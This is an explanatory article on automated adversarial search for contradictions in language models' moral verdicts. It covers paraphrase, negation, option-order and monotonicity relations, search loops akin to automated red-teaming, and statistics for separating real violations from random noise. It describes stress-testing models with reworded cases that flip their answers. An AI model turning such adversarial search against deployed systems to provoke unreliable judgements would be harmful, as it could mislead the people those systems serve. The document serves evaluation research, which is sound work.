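# Automated adversarial search for inconsistencies in AI normative judgements

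## What it means to search for inconsistent normative judgements

A normative judgement is a judgement about what is right, wrong or permissible, or what ought to be done, rather than about matters of fact. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make such judgements when users ask for moral advice and when companies use them to moderate content or act on someone's behalf. It is hard to assess how good these judgements are because people disagree about the correct answers. Researchers can instead compare a model's answers with one another. A model that approves an act in one wording and condemns it in an equivalent wording has made a mistake, whichever verdict is better. Automated adversarial search uses programs to find such pairs of answers. It is called adversarial because the programs look for cases where the model fails rather than typical cases.

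Suppose a manager opens an employee's locker without asking, after a colleague reports a theft. Asked whether this was wrong, the target model (the AI system under test) might answer that it was acceptable, since the locker belongs to the company and theft is serious. If the case is reworded so that a supervisor opens a worker's locker without asking, after a co-worker reports a theft, the same model might object that the worker had a right to privacy. A reader can see that the two answers are inconsistent without deciding whether the worker had that right.

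### Why an answer key is hard to write

The standard way to measure an AI system is with a benchmark, which LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, describe as a dataset together with a metric. A face-recognition benchmark can have an answer key because a photograph either shows a given person or does not. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no such key can exist for ethics. Part of their argument concerns the test items. Researchers have often borrowed moral dilemmas from philosophy, such as the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Philosophers use these cases to ask why an act might be permissible, and a case in which every option is objectionable makes a poor test item. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, makes the same complaint about researchers who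 treat dilemmas as ground truth, meaning the correct answers against which they score a system.

One could drop the dilemmas and ask many people to judge everyday cases. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the model's verdicts with a reference standard, often crowd-workers' votes or experts' opinions. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Researchers therefore have to pool people's verdicts, and different pooling methods produce different answer keys.

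The pooled key can even contradict itself. Suppose three raters all accept that the locker search was permissible only if it is true both that the colleague's report gave good reason for it and that good reason is enough without the employee's consent. The first rater accepts both conditions and approves the search. The second thinks the report gave good reason but consent was still necessary, and disapproves. The third thinks good reason would have been enough but the report was only hearsay, and also disapproves. By majority vote, the report gave good reason, good reason is enough, and the search was wrong, so a model that matched this key perfectly would be inconsistent.

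There could still be a key for extreme cases, and Snoswell and colleagues make that exception. But the locker case is not extreme, and neither are most questions people want advice on.

### Comparing answers instead

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Testers need a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, called a test oracle, and many programs have no practical oracle. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network, where checking the answer directly is too laborious. If the connections run both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so a tester can run the program in both directions, and any difference between the two distances reveals a bug. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points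 out that a tester can state such a relation once and then apply it to any number of generated inputs without labels.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, carried the idea over to AI systems whose answers people cannot check, either because the system is better than they are or because the correct answer is out of reach. Write $f$ for the target model, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for a set of inputs and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the unknown correct outputs. The tester picks a relation $P$ between inputs and a relation $Q$ between outputs, both of which a person can verify, such that

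$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

The model is consistent with respect to $P$ and $Q$ if its outputs $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$ satisfy $Q$ whenever the inputs satisfy $P$. Suppose the inputs satisfy $P$ but the outputs violate $Q$. If every output were correct, each $f(x_i)$ would equal $y_i$, and $Q$ would hold. So at least one output is wrong, although we can't tell which one from this alone.

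A rule of this kind is a consistency relation, and a set of cases on which the model's answers break it is a violation. In the locker example, $P$ is the condition that two texts describe the same act in the same circumstances, and $Q$ is the condition that they receive the same verdict. Other relations require opposite answers, or answers in a certain order. Fluri and colleagues tested an ordering by asking GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, then asking again with altered criminal records. In 78 cases the model denied bail on the original record and approved it on a worse one. These are violations even if we don't know who deserved bail, because an extra felony should not improve a suspect's chances.

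The framework assumes, as Fluri and colleagues state openly, that the ground truth exists but is unknown. This is harmless in chess, because every position has a definite value under perfect play, but it is disputed in ethics. Carini's *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality* reports that 62% of the nearly 2,000 philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey accept or lean toward moral realism, while 26% accept or lean toward anti-realism. Moral realism is roughly the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion.

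An anti-realist can keep most of the argument by making it conditional. On any moral outlook that requires the same verdict for both wordings of the locker case, at least one of the model's answers is wrong, whether the outlook strictly defends privacy or company property. The argument then needs people to agree only that the two verdicts should match, which is much easier than getting them to agree on the verdict itself. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) builds a similar condition into its test by prompting models to judge slightly varied scenarios under the same ethical stance, so that a switch from, say, utilitarian to duty-based reasoning cannot excuse a change of verdict.

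A pluralist may still reply that in a close case both verdicts are reasonable, so neither is a mistake on its own. This seems right, and it means the inconsistency shows only that the model treats like cases differently, not that one of its answers is false. Treating like cases differently is still a fault by pluralists' own standards, since Snoswell and colleagues count consistency across morally similar situations among the marks of a reasonable agent. A consistent model may still judge badly, and *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measures consistency and quality of judgement separately.

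### Soundness before completeness

A test is sound if every violation it reports is real, and complete if it reports every violation. Fluri and colleagues chose soundness, working mainly with "hard" relations, which hold without exception, and accepted that they would find fewer errors. This choice suits the method because one counterexample is enough to show that a model is inconsistent, whereas proving consistency over all inputs is intractable for most relations. However, finding no violations is little evidence that a model is consistent. For example, a model that approved of everything would pass every test that checks whether its verdict stays the same when a case is reworded.

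Soundness is easy to secure in chess, where a mirrored position is exactly equivalent to the original, but much harder in ordinary language. Replacing "without asking" with "without permission" in the locker case can change the facts, even though the two versions look like paraphrases. If a company's rules give managers standing permission to open lockers, a manager can search one without asking and still have permission. A model that accepts the search in one version and condemns it in the other may therefore be responding correctly to the wording, and a test that requires the same verdict would report a false violation.

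False alarms of this sort are common when programs do the rewriting. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 such tests on three language models, using 36 relations for tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering. The models failed 18% of the tests on average across relations, but only about 62% of the 937 reported violations that the researchers inspected by hand were real. The paper attributes most of the false alarms to limits of the method itself. False alarms are probably at least as common in moral cases, because changing a single word can change a fact that the verdict depends on.

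Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase facts from human-rights cases and checked the paraphrases themselves, but they concede that some unsound ones may have remained. They expect that as models improve and violations become rarer, testers may have to accept looser relations to find any, and have people or trustworthy models sort the results.

### The search loop

$P$ and $Q$ settle what counts as a violation. They give no help in finding one, and there are more ways to retell the locker story than anyone could try. A search program works through them in a loop:

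1. Choose a seed case, the starting case for the search. Here it is the manager who opens the locker.
2. Change it to produce a variant, a new version whose required relation to the seed the tester knows. The program might replace "manager" with "supervisor", or put the theft report at the start of the story.
3. Query the target model on the seed and on the variant.
4. Score the disagreement between the two answers.
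5. Keep the variant or discard it, and return to step 2.

A numerical score lets the program detect progress before the verdict changes. Suppose that the model rates the wrongness of an act from 0 to 1, and that the tester reads anything above 0.5 as "wrong". The seed receives 0.30 and the first variant 0.42. The verdict is the same, but the score has risen, so the program keeps this variant and alters it further. The next version may reach 0.55, which flips the verdict. With only yes-or-no answers, the program could not have distinguished the first variant from a useless one. In symbols, the program looks for the variant $x'$ that makes the distance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ as large as possible while $P(x, x')$ still holds. That condition has to hold between the latest version and the original seed, since ten small, harmless changes can add up to a different story.

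A seed and its variants form a case family, and the flip rate is the share of variants whose verdict differs from the seed's. Part of any flip rate may be due to chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

The loop has the same structure as automated red-teaming, in which developers simulate attacks on their own system to find its weaknesses. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2025), a survey of that field, divides every such search into a state space, a search goal and a search operation. Its example is a program that explores a graph, where the state space is the set of all nodes, the goal is a node with some desired property, and the operation is the step from one node to the next. For the locker case, the state space contains all the ways of telling the story, the goal is a version that gets a different verdict from the seed, and the operation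 is any change that turns one version into another, such as swapping a word or having a language model rewrite the text.

The two kinds of search have different goals. Ordinary red-teaming looks for a harmful output, which a classifier or a person can recognise from that output alone. A search for inconsistencies looks for outputs that conflict with each other, and these count as inconsistent only if their inputs really stand in the relation $P$. The program therefore has to keep track of the cases as well as the answers.

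### Three ways of finding cases

People can write the cases by hand, a program can generate them by a fixed recipe, or a program can search adaptively, using the target model's earlier answers to choose the next cases.

Hand-written sets are small because somebody has to invent each case, word it and confirm how it relates to the others. Lin and colleagues call the equivalent work for red-teaming prompts tedious. One set in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues consists of eight vignettes in medical ethics. Such sets also reflect what their authors thought to test. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all the papers present scenarios in which the morally relevant features already stand out. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) also count this among the main shortcomings of the literature in *Discerning What Matters*. Where researchers organised their cases by an ethical or psychological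 theory, the theory was nearly always Western. An author who thinks of the locker case as a question about privacy will vary who owns the locker and what the employee was told, but may not think to vary the manager's job title or the order of the sentences, and a model could be fragile on those points.

A fixed recipe removes much of the labour. The tester writes a set of changes once, and a program applies them to every seed, regardless of the target model's answers. The bail experiment worked this way, with ten altered records for each suspect. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) also altered moral scenarios in set ways and counted how often four models changed their verdicts. Recipes can produce very large sets, such as one that Snoswell and colleagues mention with over 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. Because every model gets the same cases, their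 flip rates can be compared. But the program uses as many queries on changes that never alter the model's verdict as on changes that do.

Adaptive search concentrates queries where the model's answers have already varied, as Fluri and colleagues did with a chess engine. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, in red-teaming generally, adaptive search could combine the depth of manual testing with the comparability of fixed test sets, using a set number of queries. Manual testing alone is expensive and hard to repeat. Because adaptive search looks for flips, a high share of its queries will produce them, and that share doesn't estimate how often the model contradicts itself in ordinary use. The search also still depends partly on people's choices of seeds and permitted changes.

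Some methods fall between a recipe and an adaptive search. In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmless prompts to add one of five kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a conflict of interest. A program checked each rewrite for words that signal the pressure, such as "urgent", and the researchers discarded and regenerated any that failed the check. This step is a recipe because it does not use the target model's answers. In later rounds, each prompt continues the conversation and so depends on the target model's last reply, but the program does not choose prompts for how likely they are to cause a failure. The researchers also scored toxicity, unsafe advice and refusals rather than agreement between verdicts. Their rewrites would need care if used to test consistency. In their example, a question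 about resolving a workplace dispute fairly becomes one in which the colleague is a close friend and the manager expects support, and a sensible adviser might well answer those two questions differently.

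## Which answers must agree: paraphrase, negation and symmetry

Before querying the target model, a tester has to decide how the answers to a seed case and its variant should relate. If the variant only rewords the locker story, the verdict should stay the same. If it denies what the seed asserted, the answer should usually change, but the tester must take care in specifying how. Some of these relations follow from the meaning of the words, while others hold only if a particular moral claim is true, so violating them is weaker evidence of a mistake.

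### Paraphrase

Here the relation is simply same facts, same verdict. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are wordings of one case and $f(x)$ is the model's rating of the act's wrongness from 0 to 1, the size of the violation is the largest gap between any two ratings:

$$\max_{i,j} |f(x_i) - f(x_j)|.$$

Suppose a model rates the locker search 0.30 in the original wording, 0.35 when the theft report comes first, and 0.60 when "supervisor" replaces "manager". The violation is then 0.30. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 how likely each of 104 future events was, in several wordings, and applied the same formula to the answers. The violation exceeded 0.2 for 31% of the events with GPT-3.5-turbo and for 12.5% with GPT-4.

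The weakness of paraphrase tests is that a rewording may change the facts, as with "without asking" and "without permission". The meaning changes even in the worked example that Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo to show it how to paraphrase legal facts. The "several plots" of inherited land in the original become "numerous" plots in one paraphrase and "a few" in another. That difference could matter in a case that depended on how poor the applicant was.

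A model that answers "yes" to every question passes any paraphrase test. Detecting this requires a pair of questions that cannot both be correctly answered "yes".

### Negation

Take the sentences "The manager should open the locker" and "The manager should not open the locker", where "should" means what the manager ought to do all things considered. They can't both be true. They can both be false, though, because opening the locker may be optional, so that the manager does nothing wrong either way. Logicians call such sentences contraries. A model may coherently reject both of them but may not accept both. If $a(S)$ is 1 when the model agrees with sentence $S$ and 0 when it disagrees, the relation is

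$$a(\text{should } X) + a(\text{should not } X) \leq 1.$$

"Permissible" and "impermissible" leave no room in the middle. If the search was not permissible it was impermissible, so exactly one of the two sentences is true, which makes them contradictories:

$$a(\text{permissible } X) + a(\text{impermissible } X) = 1.$$

This test is stricter because rejecting both sentences also counts as a violation. It also works with probabilities, which should sum to 1. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 that the search was permissible and 0.6 that it was impermissible, the sum is too high by 0.3. When Fluri and colleagues ran this check on 175 pairs of forecasting questions, the sum differed from 1 by more than 0.2 in 53% of the pairs with GPT-3.5-turbo and 11% with GPT-4.

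The weak point of the stricter test is how it handles abstention. Someone who can't decide whether the search was permissible may be unwilling to agree with either sentence, and a tester who accepts only "agree" or "disagree" will record that person as rejecting both.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, used the looser pair, "should" and "should not", to test 16 models on 14 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job for a store that would be easy to rob. The model read the dilemma and then a proposal, and had to agree or disagree with the proposal. Each proposal came in four framings, which for the locker case would be:

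- They should open the locker.
- They should not open the locker.
- They should find the thief even if it means they must open the locker.
- They should not find the thief if it means they must open the locker.

Elkins and Chun collected 30 answers from each model for every dilemma and framing, nearly 27,000 in total. To compare the framings, they put all the answers on one scale. Agreeing that someone should do the act counts as endorsing it, and so does disagreeing that they should not. If $E_k$ is the share of answers that endorse the act under framing $k$, their Negation Sensitivity Index is the highest rate minus the lowest:

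$$\text{NSI} = \max_k E_k - \min_k E_k.$$

An index of 0 means the framing makes no difference to the endorsement rate. An index of 1 means the model never endorses the act under one framing and always does under another. The endorsement rates for the three groups of models were as follows.

| Framing | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do the act | 24% | 25% | 37% |
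| Should not do the act | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| Should pursue the goal even if it means the act | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| Should not pursue the goal if it means the act | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The small open models are four systems that anyone can download, with 1 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Negation alone may not explain their jump to 100%, because the last framing also adds the goal and a condition. A person could disagree that "they should not find the thief if it means they must open the locker" because they think thieves ought to be caught. Elkins and Chun therefore attribute only the difference between the first two rows to negation.

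Even the rise from 24% to 77% doesn't by itself prove inconsistency. The small models disagreed with "should" 76% of the time and with "should not" 77% of the time, so they must have rejected both sentences in at least half of all pairs of answers. The two sentences are contraries, so both can be false if the act is optional. Elkins and Chun concede this but reply that the models did not treat the acts as optional. Human coders read 198 of the answers, including the models' explanations, and found only one that called the act permissible but not required. This is fairly convincing, especially as the acts include planting evidence and cheating in an exam. But the case against the small models then rests on their explanations, not on their verdicts alone. The same coding also showed that the agree/disagree format exaggerates how often models endorse an act.

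The Chinese models had a smaller swing, but it is harder to excuse logically. They agreed with "should" 37% of the time and with "should not" 79% of the time. These add up to 116%, so the models accepted both sentences in at least 16% of pairs. The index doesn't show this because it ignores the direction of a swing. Elkins and Chun therefore also report the sum of the two agreement rates minus 1, which is −0.54 for the small open models, −0.08 for the US models and +0.16 for the Chinese ones. If we read the contraries strictly, only a positive value proves an inconsistency without further evidence. A model that answered by tossing a coin would score zero, so a value of zero doesn't prove coherence.

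Models varied widely within each group. Across all four framings, the index ranged from 0.86 for two of the small models to 0.18 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini-3-Flash, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, also a commercial model, scored 0.71. xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 in its ordinary version and 0.20 in a version that reasons before it answers. All these systems have since had successors. Results also depended on the dilemma. In the robbery case, the US models endorsed the robbery 40% of the time under "should rob" and 98% of the time under "should not rob". The average index was 0.65 for financial dilemmas and 0.36 for medical ones, but each field had only two dilemmas, so this gap may not hold with more dilemmas.

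Elkins and Chun suspect that the models react to a word like "rob" and give too little weight to the "not". A model that ignored the "not" would give the same reply to both sentences, but so would a model with a general habit of saying "no". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found such a habit when they compared several models with human participants on realistic dilemmas. Unlike the human participants, most of the models leaned towards "no", and so reversed their advice when the question was worded the other way round.

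The models also preferred inaction to action, more strongly than people do. A tester has to ask both versions of a question to distinguish this preference from a tendency to answer "no". A model with either habit will answer "no" to "Should the manager open the locker?" If the question is instead "Should the manager leave the locker closed?", a model that prefers inaction answers "yes", which is the same advice as before. A model that tends to answer "no" does so again, and has now recommended both courses, or at least refused to recommend either.

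The human comparison helps with the problem of contraries. If the wording had invited the reading that the act was optional, people could also have answered "no" to both versions, and would presumably have shown the same bias. Cheung and colleagues also found the bias in more everyday dilemmas, and think it probably comes from the fine-tuning, or additional training, that turns a language model into a chatbot.

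### The order and labels of the options

Testers often avoid yes-or-no questions and ask the model to choose between two lettered options, but this allows other habits to interfere. If $M(x, y)$ is the action the model chooses when the tester presents action $x$ first and action $y$ second, symmetry requires that

$$M(x, y) = M(y, x).$$

The order in which someone lists two actions is no reason to prefer either, so expecting a model to choose the same action in either order is about as safe as a consistency requirement on moral questions can be. The weak point is measurement. In *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (2024), Zhou, Guo and colleagues showed that different ways of swapping two options can give opposite results for the same model.

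Each option in a list has a text, a letter and a position. A context swap exchanges the two texts and leaves the letters in place. An option swap exchanges the letters and leaves the texts in place. A full swap exchanges both, so each text keeps its letter but changes position. The table below applies the three swaps to the locker case and adds two imaginary models, one that always chooses B and one that always chooses the option listed first.

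| Arrangement | First line | Second line | "Always B" chooses | "Always first" chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Open | B. Leave closed | Leave closed | Open |
| Context swap | A. Leave closed | B. Open | Open | Leave closed |
| Option swap | B. Open | A. Leave closed | Open | Open |
| Full swap | B. Leave closed | A. Open | Leave closed | Leave closed |

The model that always chooses B keeps its original choice under the full swap and changes it under the other two. The model that always chooses the first line keeps its choice only under the option swap. Neither model's choice depends on what the options say about lockers, but each model looks perfectly consistent if the tester uses only the swap that leaves its choice unchanged.

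Real models came close to both patterns. Zhou and colleagues tested twelve models on 1,367 two-option questions. About half were ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die, and the rest had an obvious answer. On the ambiguous questions, Meta's Llama-2-13b, which tended to choose B, kept its choice in 18.7% of cases under the context swap, 10.7% under the option swap and 90.0% under the full swap. Google's Gemma-2b kept its choice in 31.9%, 88.2% and 39.6% of cases in the same three tests, as expected of a model that chooses by line. These models are long out of date, but order effects persist in newer ones.

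Zhou and colleagues average the three scores after adjusting each for the estimated strength of the two habits. The adjustment makes little difference overall. On ambiguous questions, the adjusted average for the twelve models is 60.7%, and the plain average of the published scores is about 62%. Averaging is too generous, because a model that always chose B would score 0%, 0% and 100%, a plain average of 33%, without having any view on the questions. For a search meant to report violations, it seems better to count a case as consistent only if the model chooses the same action in all four arrangements.

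One could also remove the letters and have the model repeat the text of the action it prefers. With GPT-3.5-turbo, this raised average consistency on the ambiguous questions from 54% to 72%. Replacing A and B with C and D raised it to 69%. But on the questions with an obvious answer, the same replacement cut consistency from 78% to 43%, which Zhou and colleagues had not expected.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing only the labels on the options can change a model's choices. They re-examined a study by Takemoto that gave language models dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. When they changed Takemoto's labels for the two outcomes from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", leaving the outcomes the same, the answer changed in 53%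 of dilemmas for Llama-2-7B, 38% for Mistral-7B, 36% for Llama-3-8B and 20% for Llama-3.1-70B. Rewriting the instruction "Respond with one word only" as a question changed 69% of Llama-2-7B's answers and 11% of Llama-3.1-70B's. The models ran with some randomness in their output, so part of each figure may be due to chance.

Habits like these can look like moral values. In Takemoto's data, outcomes were unevenly spread over the labels. For example, the outcome that favoured men over women was "Case 1" about three times as often as "Case 2", so a model that chose "Case 1" regardless of content would seem to value men's lives more. After Oh and Demberg balanced the data, some of these preferences disappeared. One version of the OLMo model, which picked "Case 2" in 99% of dilemmas, had almost no preference on many of the dimensions they measured. Testers should therefore balance order and labels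 even when they aren't testing symmetry.

In both studies, the models were more consistent when the right answer was obvious. Mistral-7B kept its choice at least 95% of the time under every swap on Zhou and colleagues' easy questions, but only 51% under the option swap on the ambiguous ones. Labels and order probably decide the answer mainly when the model has little preference between the actions. An adversarial search for flips will therefore find them most easily in close cases like the locker search, where a pluralist would say that either verdict is reasonable.

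### The people in the case

A tester can also swap the people. If $s(x)$ is case $x$ with one feature of a person changed, for example with a woman's locker instead of a man's, the relation is

$$f(x) = f(s(x)).$$

A symmetry swap changes one of the facts, whereas a paraphrase keeps them all the same. The verdict has to stay the same only if the changed fact is morally irrelevant, which is itself a moral claim. Nearly everyone would agree that the employee's sex is irrelevant in the locker case. Swapping the manager and the employee does make a moral difference, because an employee who opens the manager's locker has no comparable authority to investigate a theft. Other features are less clear. If the employee is a sixteen-year-old apprentice, some people will think the manager had a stronger duty to ask first, and others will see no difference.

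Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which they varied protected attributes (personal characteristics covered by discrimination law) in four dilemmas. All nine models showed significant biases, and their preferences differed by model and dilemma. Such a result is inconsistent only if the attribute should not have affected the judgement. That is easy to defend for many attributes. But Oh and Demberg recount that people in the original Moral Machine experiment tended to prioritise the safety of the young. Someone who shares that priority can consistently judge two otherwise identical accidents differently because of the victims' ages.

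If a model's answer flips once when the people in a case are swapped, the model may therefore be applying a principle that the tester rejects, or it may have no stable principle. Testing more variants can help to show which. A model that favours the young in every wording has a principle, though it may be a bad one. If the model favours the young in one wording and the old in a paraphrase of it, the tester can conclude that the answers are inconsistent without settling whether age matters.

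### Worse conduct, better verdict

The last relation requires the answers to come in a certain order. Write $x \preceq x'$ if the conduct in $x'$ is at least as bad as the conduct in $x$ in every respect. Then the rating of wrongness should not fall:

$$x \preceq x' \implies f(x) \leq f(x').$$

If the manager opens the locker and also reads the private letters inside, the model should rate this as at least as wrong as opening the locker alone. The order is only partial because many pairs of cases have no clear ranking, such as opening the locker without asking and getting the employee's consent with a lie. For a longer series of cases, each worse than the one before, Fluri and colleagues' formula for trends over time could measure inconsistency. The formula is $(1 - \rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation, here between the severity of the cases and the model's ratings. The result is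 0 if the ratings always rise with severity and 1 if they always fall.

Fluri and colleagues tested this relation in 2023 by asking GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions. For each suspect, they made five worse and five better versions of the record, each with one or two items changed, such as the seriousness of the charge or the number of earlier crimes. They found violations for 78 of 1,560 suspects, including cases in which a worse record changed a refusal only to "undecided". Only ten of the 78 were reversals between yes and no, and in only three of those ten the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one.

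The test works only if the order really applies to the question being asked. Earlier researchers had used similar records to ask whether a suspect would commit another crime within two years. But an extra conviction might conceivably lower the true chance of reoffending. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead, because releasing someone on account of an extra conviction would be plainly unfair.

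Moral cases need the same care, because a change that makes an act worse in one respect can make it better in another. Suppose the manager opens all twenty lockers instead of one. This invades more people's privacy, but it no longer singles out one employee on the word of a colleague. If a model rates the wider search as less wrong, the reason may be fairness, and a tester who ranked the two cases by the number of lockers opened would report a false violation.

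## Telling a violation from random variation

A language model draws each word partly at random, so it can call the locker search wrong once and acceptable when asked the same question again. If a tester asks about each wording only once, a broken relation may come from the wording or from this randomness. A model's noise floor is the rate at which it disagrees with itself on the identical question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested models on everyday dilemmas, and the noise floor of one model reached 13%. A flip rate means little until the tester compares it with this floor.

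### Scoring a disagreement

The simplest score is 1 if the verdict flips between the seed and the variant, and 0 if it doesn't. It requires only one answer to each but, as in the search loop, misses any change too small to flip the verdict.

A finer score uses the probability of each verdict. Many different texts can express the same verdict, so Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, add up the probabilities of all the answers that choose a given action. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives the formula as

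$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C_a} p(s \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the case and $C_a$ is the set of all texts $s$ that choose action $a$. The score is then the difference between this probability for the seed and for the variant. Nobody can list every such text, and companies often don't disclose the probabilities, so in practice testers ask the same question many times and count. If a model calls the search wrong in nine of ten answers to one wording and four of ten to the other, the gap is 50 percentage points.

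Repeated answers also show how unsettled the model is on a single case. The usual measure is normalised entropy,

$$\text{NE} = \frac{1}{\log K} \sum_{v} q_v \log \frac{1}{q_v},$$

where $q_v$ is the share of answers that give verdict $v$, and $K$ counts the possible verdicts. The result is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it gives all of them equally often. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used five verdicts and 15 answers per case. On that scale, a model that splits its answers 90 to 10 between two verdicts scores 0.20, and one that splits them evenly between two scores 0.43.

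A model can answer at random without being inconsistent between wordings. Suppose one model condemns or approves the locker search with equal probability in both wordings, and another always condemns it in the first wording and always approves it in the second. If we pool the wordings, both models condemn the search half the time. But the first has no gap between wordings, while the second has the largest possible gap and zero entropy within each wording. Scherrer and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty within a wording separately from inconsistency between wordings. *SaGE* (2024), an entropy-based score for free-text moral answers, takes one answer to each paraphrase, derives the rule of thumb behind it, and computes how much the rules differ in meaning. With only one answer per paraphrase, it can't separate the effect of wording from chance.

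Entropy is still useful as a warning, because cases where the model's answers vary between runs flip more often. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found correlations between entropy and flip rate of 0.23 to 0.49 across four models. They computed entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted a variant as a flip if its answer differed from run 1. If they had included run 1 in the entropy calculation, an odd answer in that run would have raised the entropy and made most variants look like flips, producing a spurious correlation.

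### How much disagreement chance produces

Suppose a model calls the locker search wrong 90% of the time in both wordings, so there is no inconsistency to find. Two single answers will still disagree whenever one is "wrong" and the other "acceptable", which happens with probability

$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18.$$

A search that asked once per wording would report about 1,800 violations in 10,000 such pairs.

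Now suppose the tester collects ten answers per wording and requires a gap of at least 50 points. If $X$ and $Y$ are the numbers of "wrong" answers to the two wordings, each follows a binomial distribution with ten trials and a probability of 0.9, and

$$P(|X - Y| \geq 5) \approx 0.0013.$$

Most of this comes from the event that one wording gets ten "wrong" answers and the other gets five. Chance now produces a false violation about 0.13% of the time, or about 13 times in 10,000 pairs. The result depends heavily on how settled the model is:

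| Rate of "wrong" in both wordings | Single answers disagree | Gap of 50 points with ten answers each | False violations in 10,000 pairs (ten answers each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 0.13% | 13 |
| 70% | 42% | 2.6% | 258 |
| 50% | 50% | 4.1% | 414 |

Close cases produce the most false violations, and an adaptive search tends to move toward them because verdicts flip most easily there.

One remedy is to compare a gap with the variation expected by chance in the same case. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) does this for probability forecasts by measuring how many standard deviations a set of answers lies from those of a hypothetical forecaster that is consistent but noisy. In the locker example, if two rates are each estimated from $n$ answers and share the same true value $p$, the gap between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$.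 With ten answers for each rate, a 50-point gap is 3.7 standard deviations if the true rate is 90%, but only 2.2 if it is 50%.

When there are few answers, the normal curve can misstate the probability of a deviation. For the deviation of 3.7 in the example, it gives about 0.02%, but the exact probability is 0.13%, six times as high. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code tests, cites a similar result, that error bars based on the normal approximation fail for small benchmarks. A tester with ten answers per wording should compute the binomial probabilities exactly or simulate them.

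Paleka and colleagues also object to treating equal gaps as equally bad. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the sum misses 1 by 0.1. The same is true of 0.89 and 0.01, but the second pair leaves a near-certain prediction with much less support. Their other measure is the profit that someone betting against the forecaster could guarantee, by which the second pair is nearly six times as bad as the first. The count of standard deviations carries over to ethics more easily than this measure does, because it is less clear what the bet would mean when no event ever settles whether the manager was right.

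Testers can also measure random variation directly by running the whole experiment with identical questions in place of the variants. Fluri and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-turbo, replacing four phrasings of each forecasting question with four copies of one phrasing. Even though each answer was the median of several runs, the four answers differed by more than 0.2 for 6% of the questions, compared with about 30% when the phrasing varied. Chance therefore accounts for no more than about a fifth of the large violations.

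Fluri and colleagues add that a model whose answers contradict each other at random shouldn't be trusted with high-stakes decisions anyway, so it is fair to count the noise as inconsistency. This seems right from the point of view of an employee whose case the model is judging. But noise and sensitivity to wording need different repairs. Averaging several answers reduces the noise but not the sensitivity to wording, so a tester should know which fault the search has found.

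The rate of chance flips also depends on which questions the tester repeats. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took the most common of three verdicts on each seed but asked about each variant once. For a model that says "wrong" 90% of the time, this lowers the rate only from 18% to about 12%, because the single answer to the variant is as noisy as before.

Another option is to set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word. When Elkins and Chun tried this on seven models, their index of sensitivity to framing rose by 0.13, although they trust only the direction of the change because they used an older scoring method. The index probably rose because a model that gives a verdict 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under another will give opposite verdicts at temperature zero. The flip is then repeatable,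 even though the wording changed the probability of the verdict by only ten percentage points. Models hosted by companies can still vary slightly at temperature zero. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that averaging repeated answers reduces noise without changing the expected result, whereas lowering the temperature changes both.

### Why a search collects noise

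If a search of 10,000 pairs produces 13 false violations and the model has only 13 real ones, half of the violations the search reports are false. The false ones are also hard to spot by their scores, because the search keeps the highest-scoring pairs and a pair can score high by chance.

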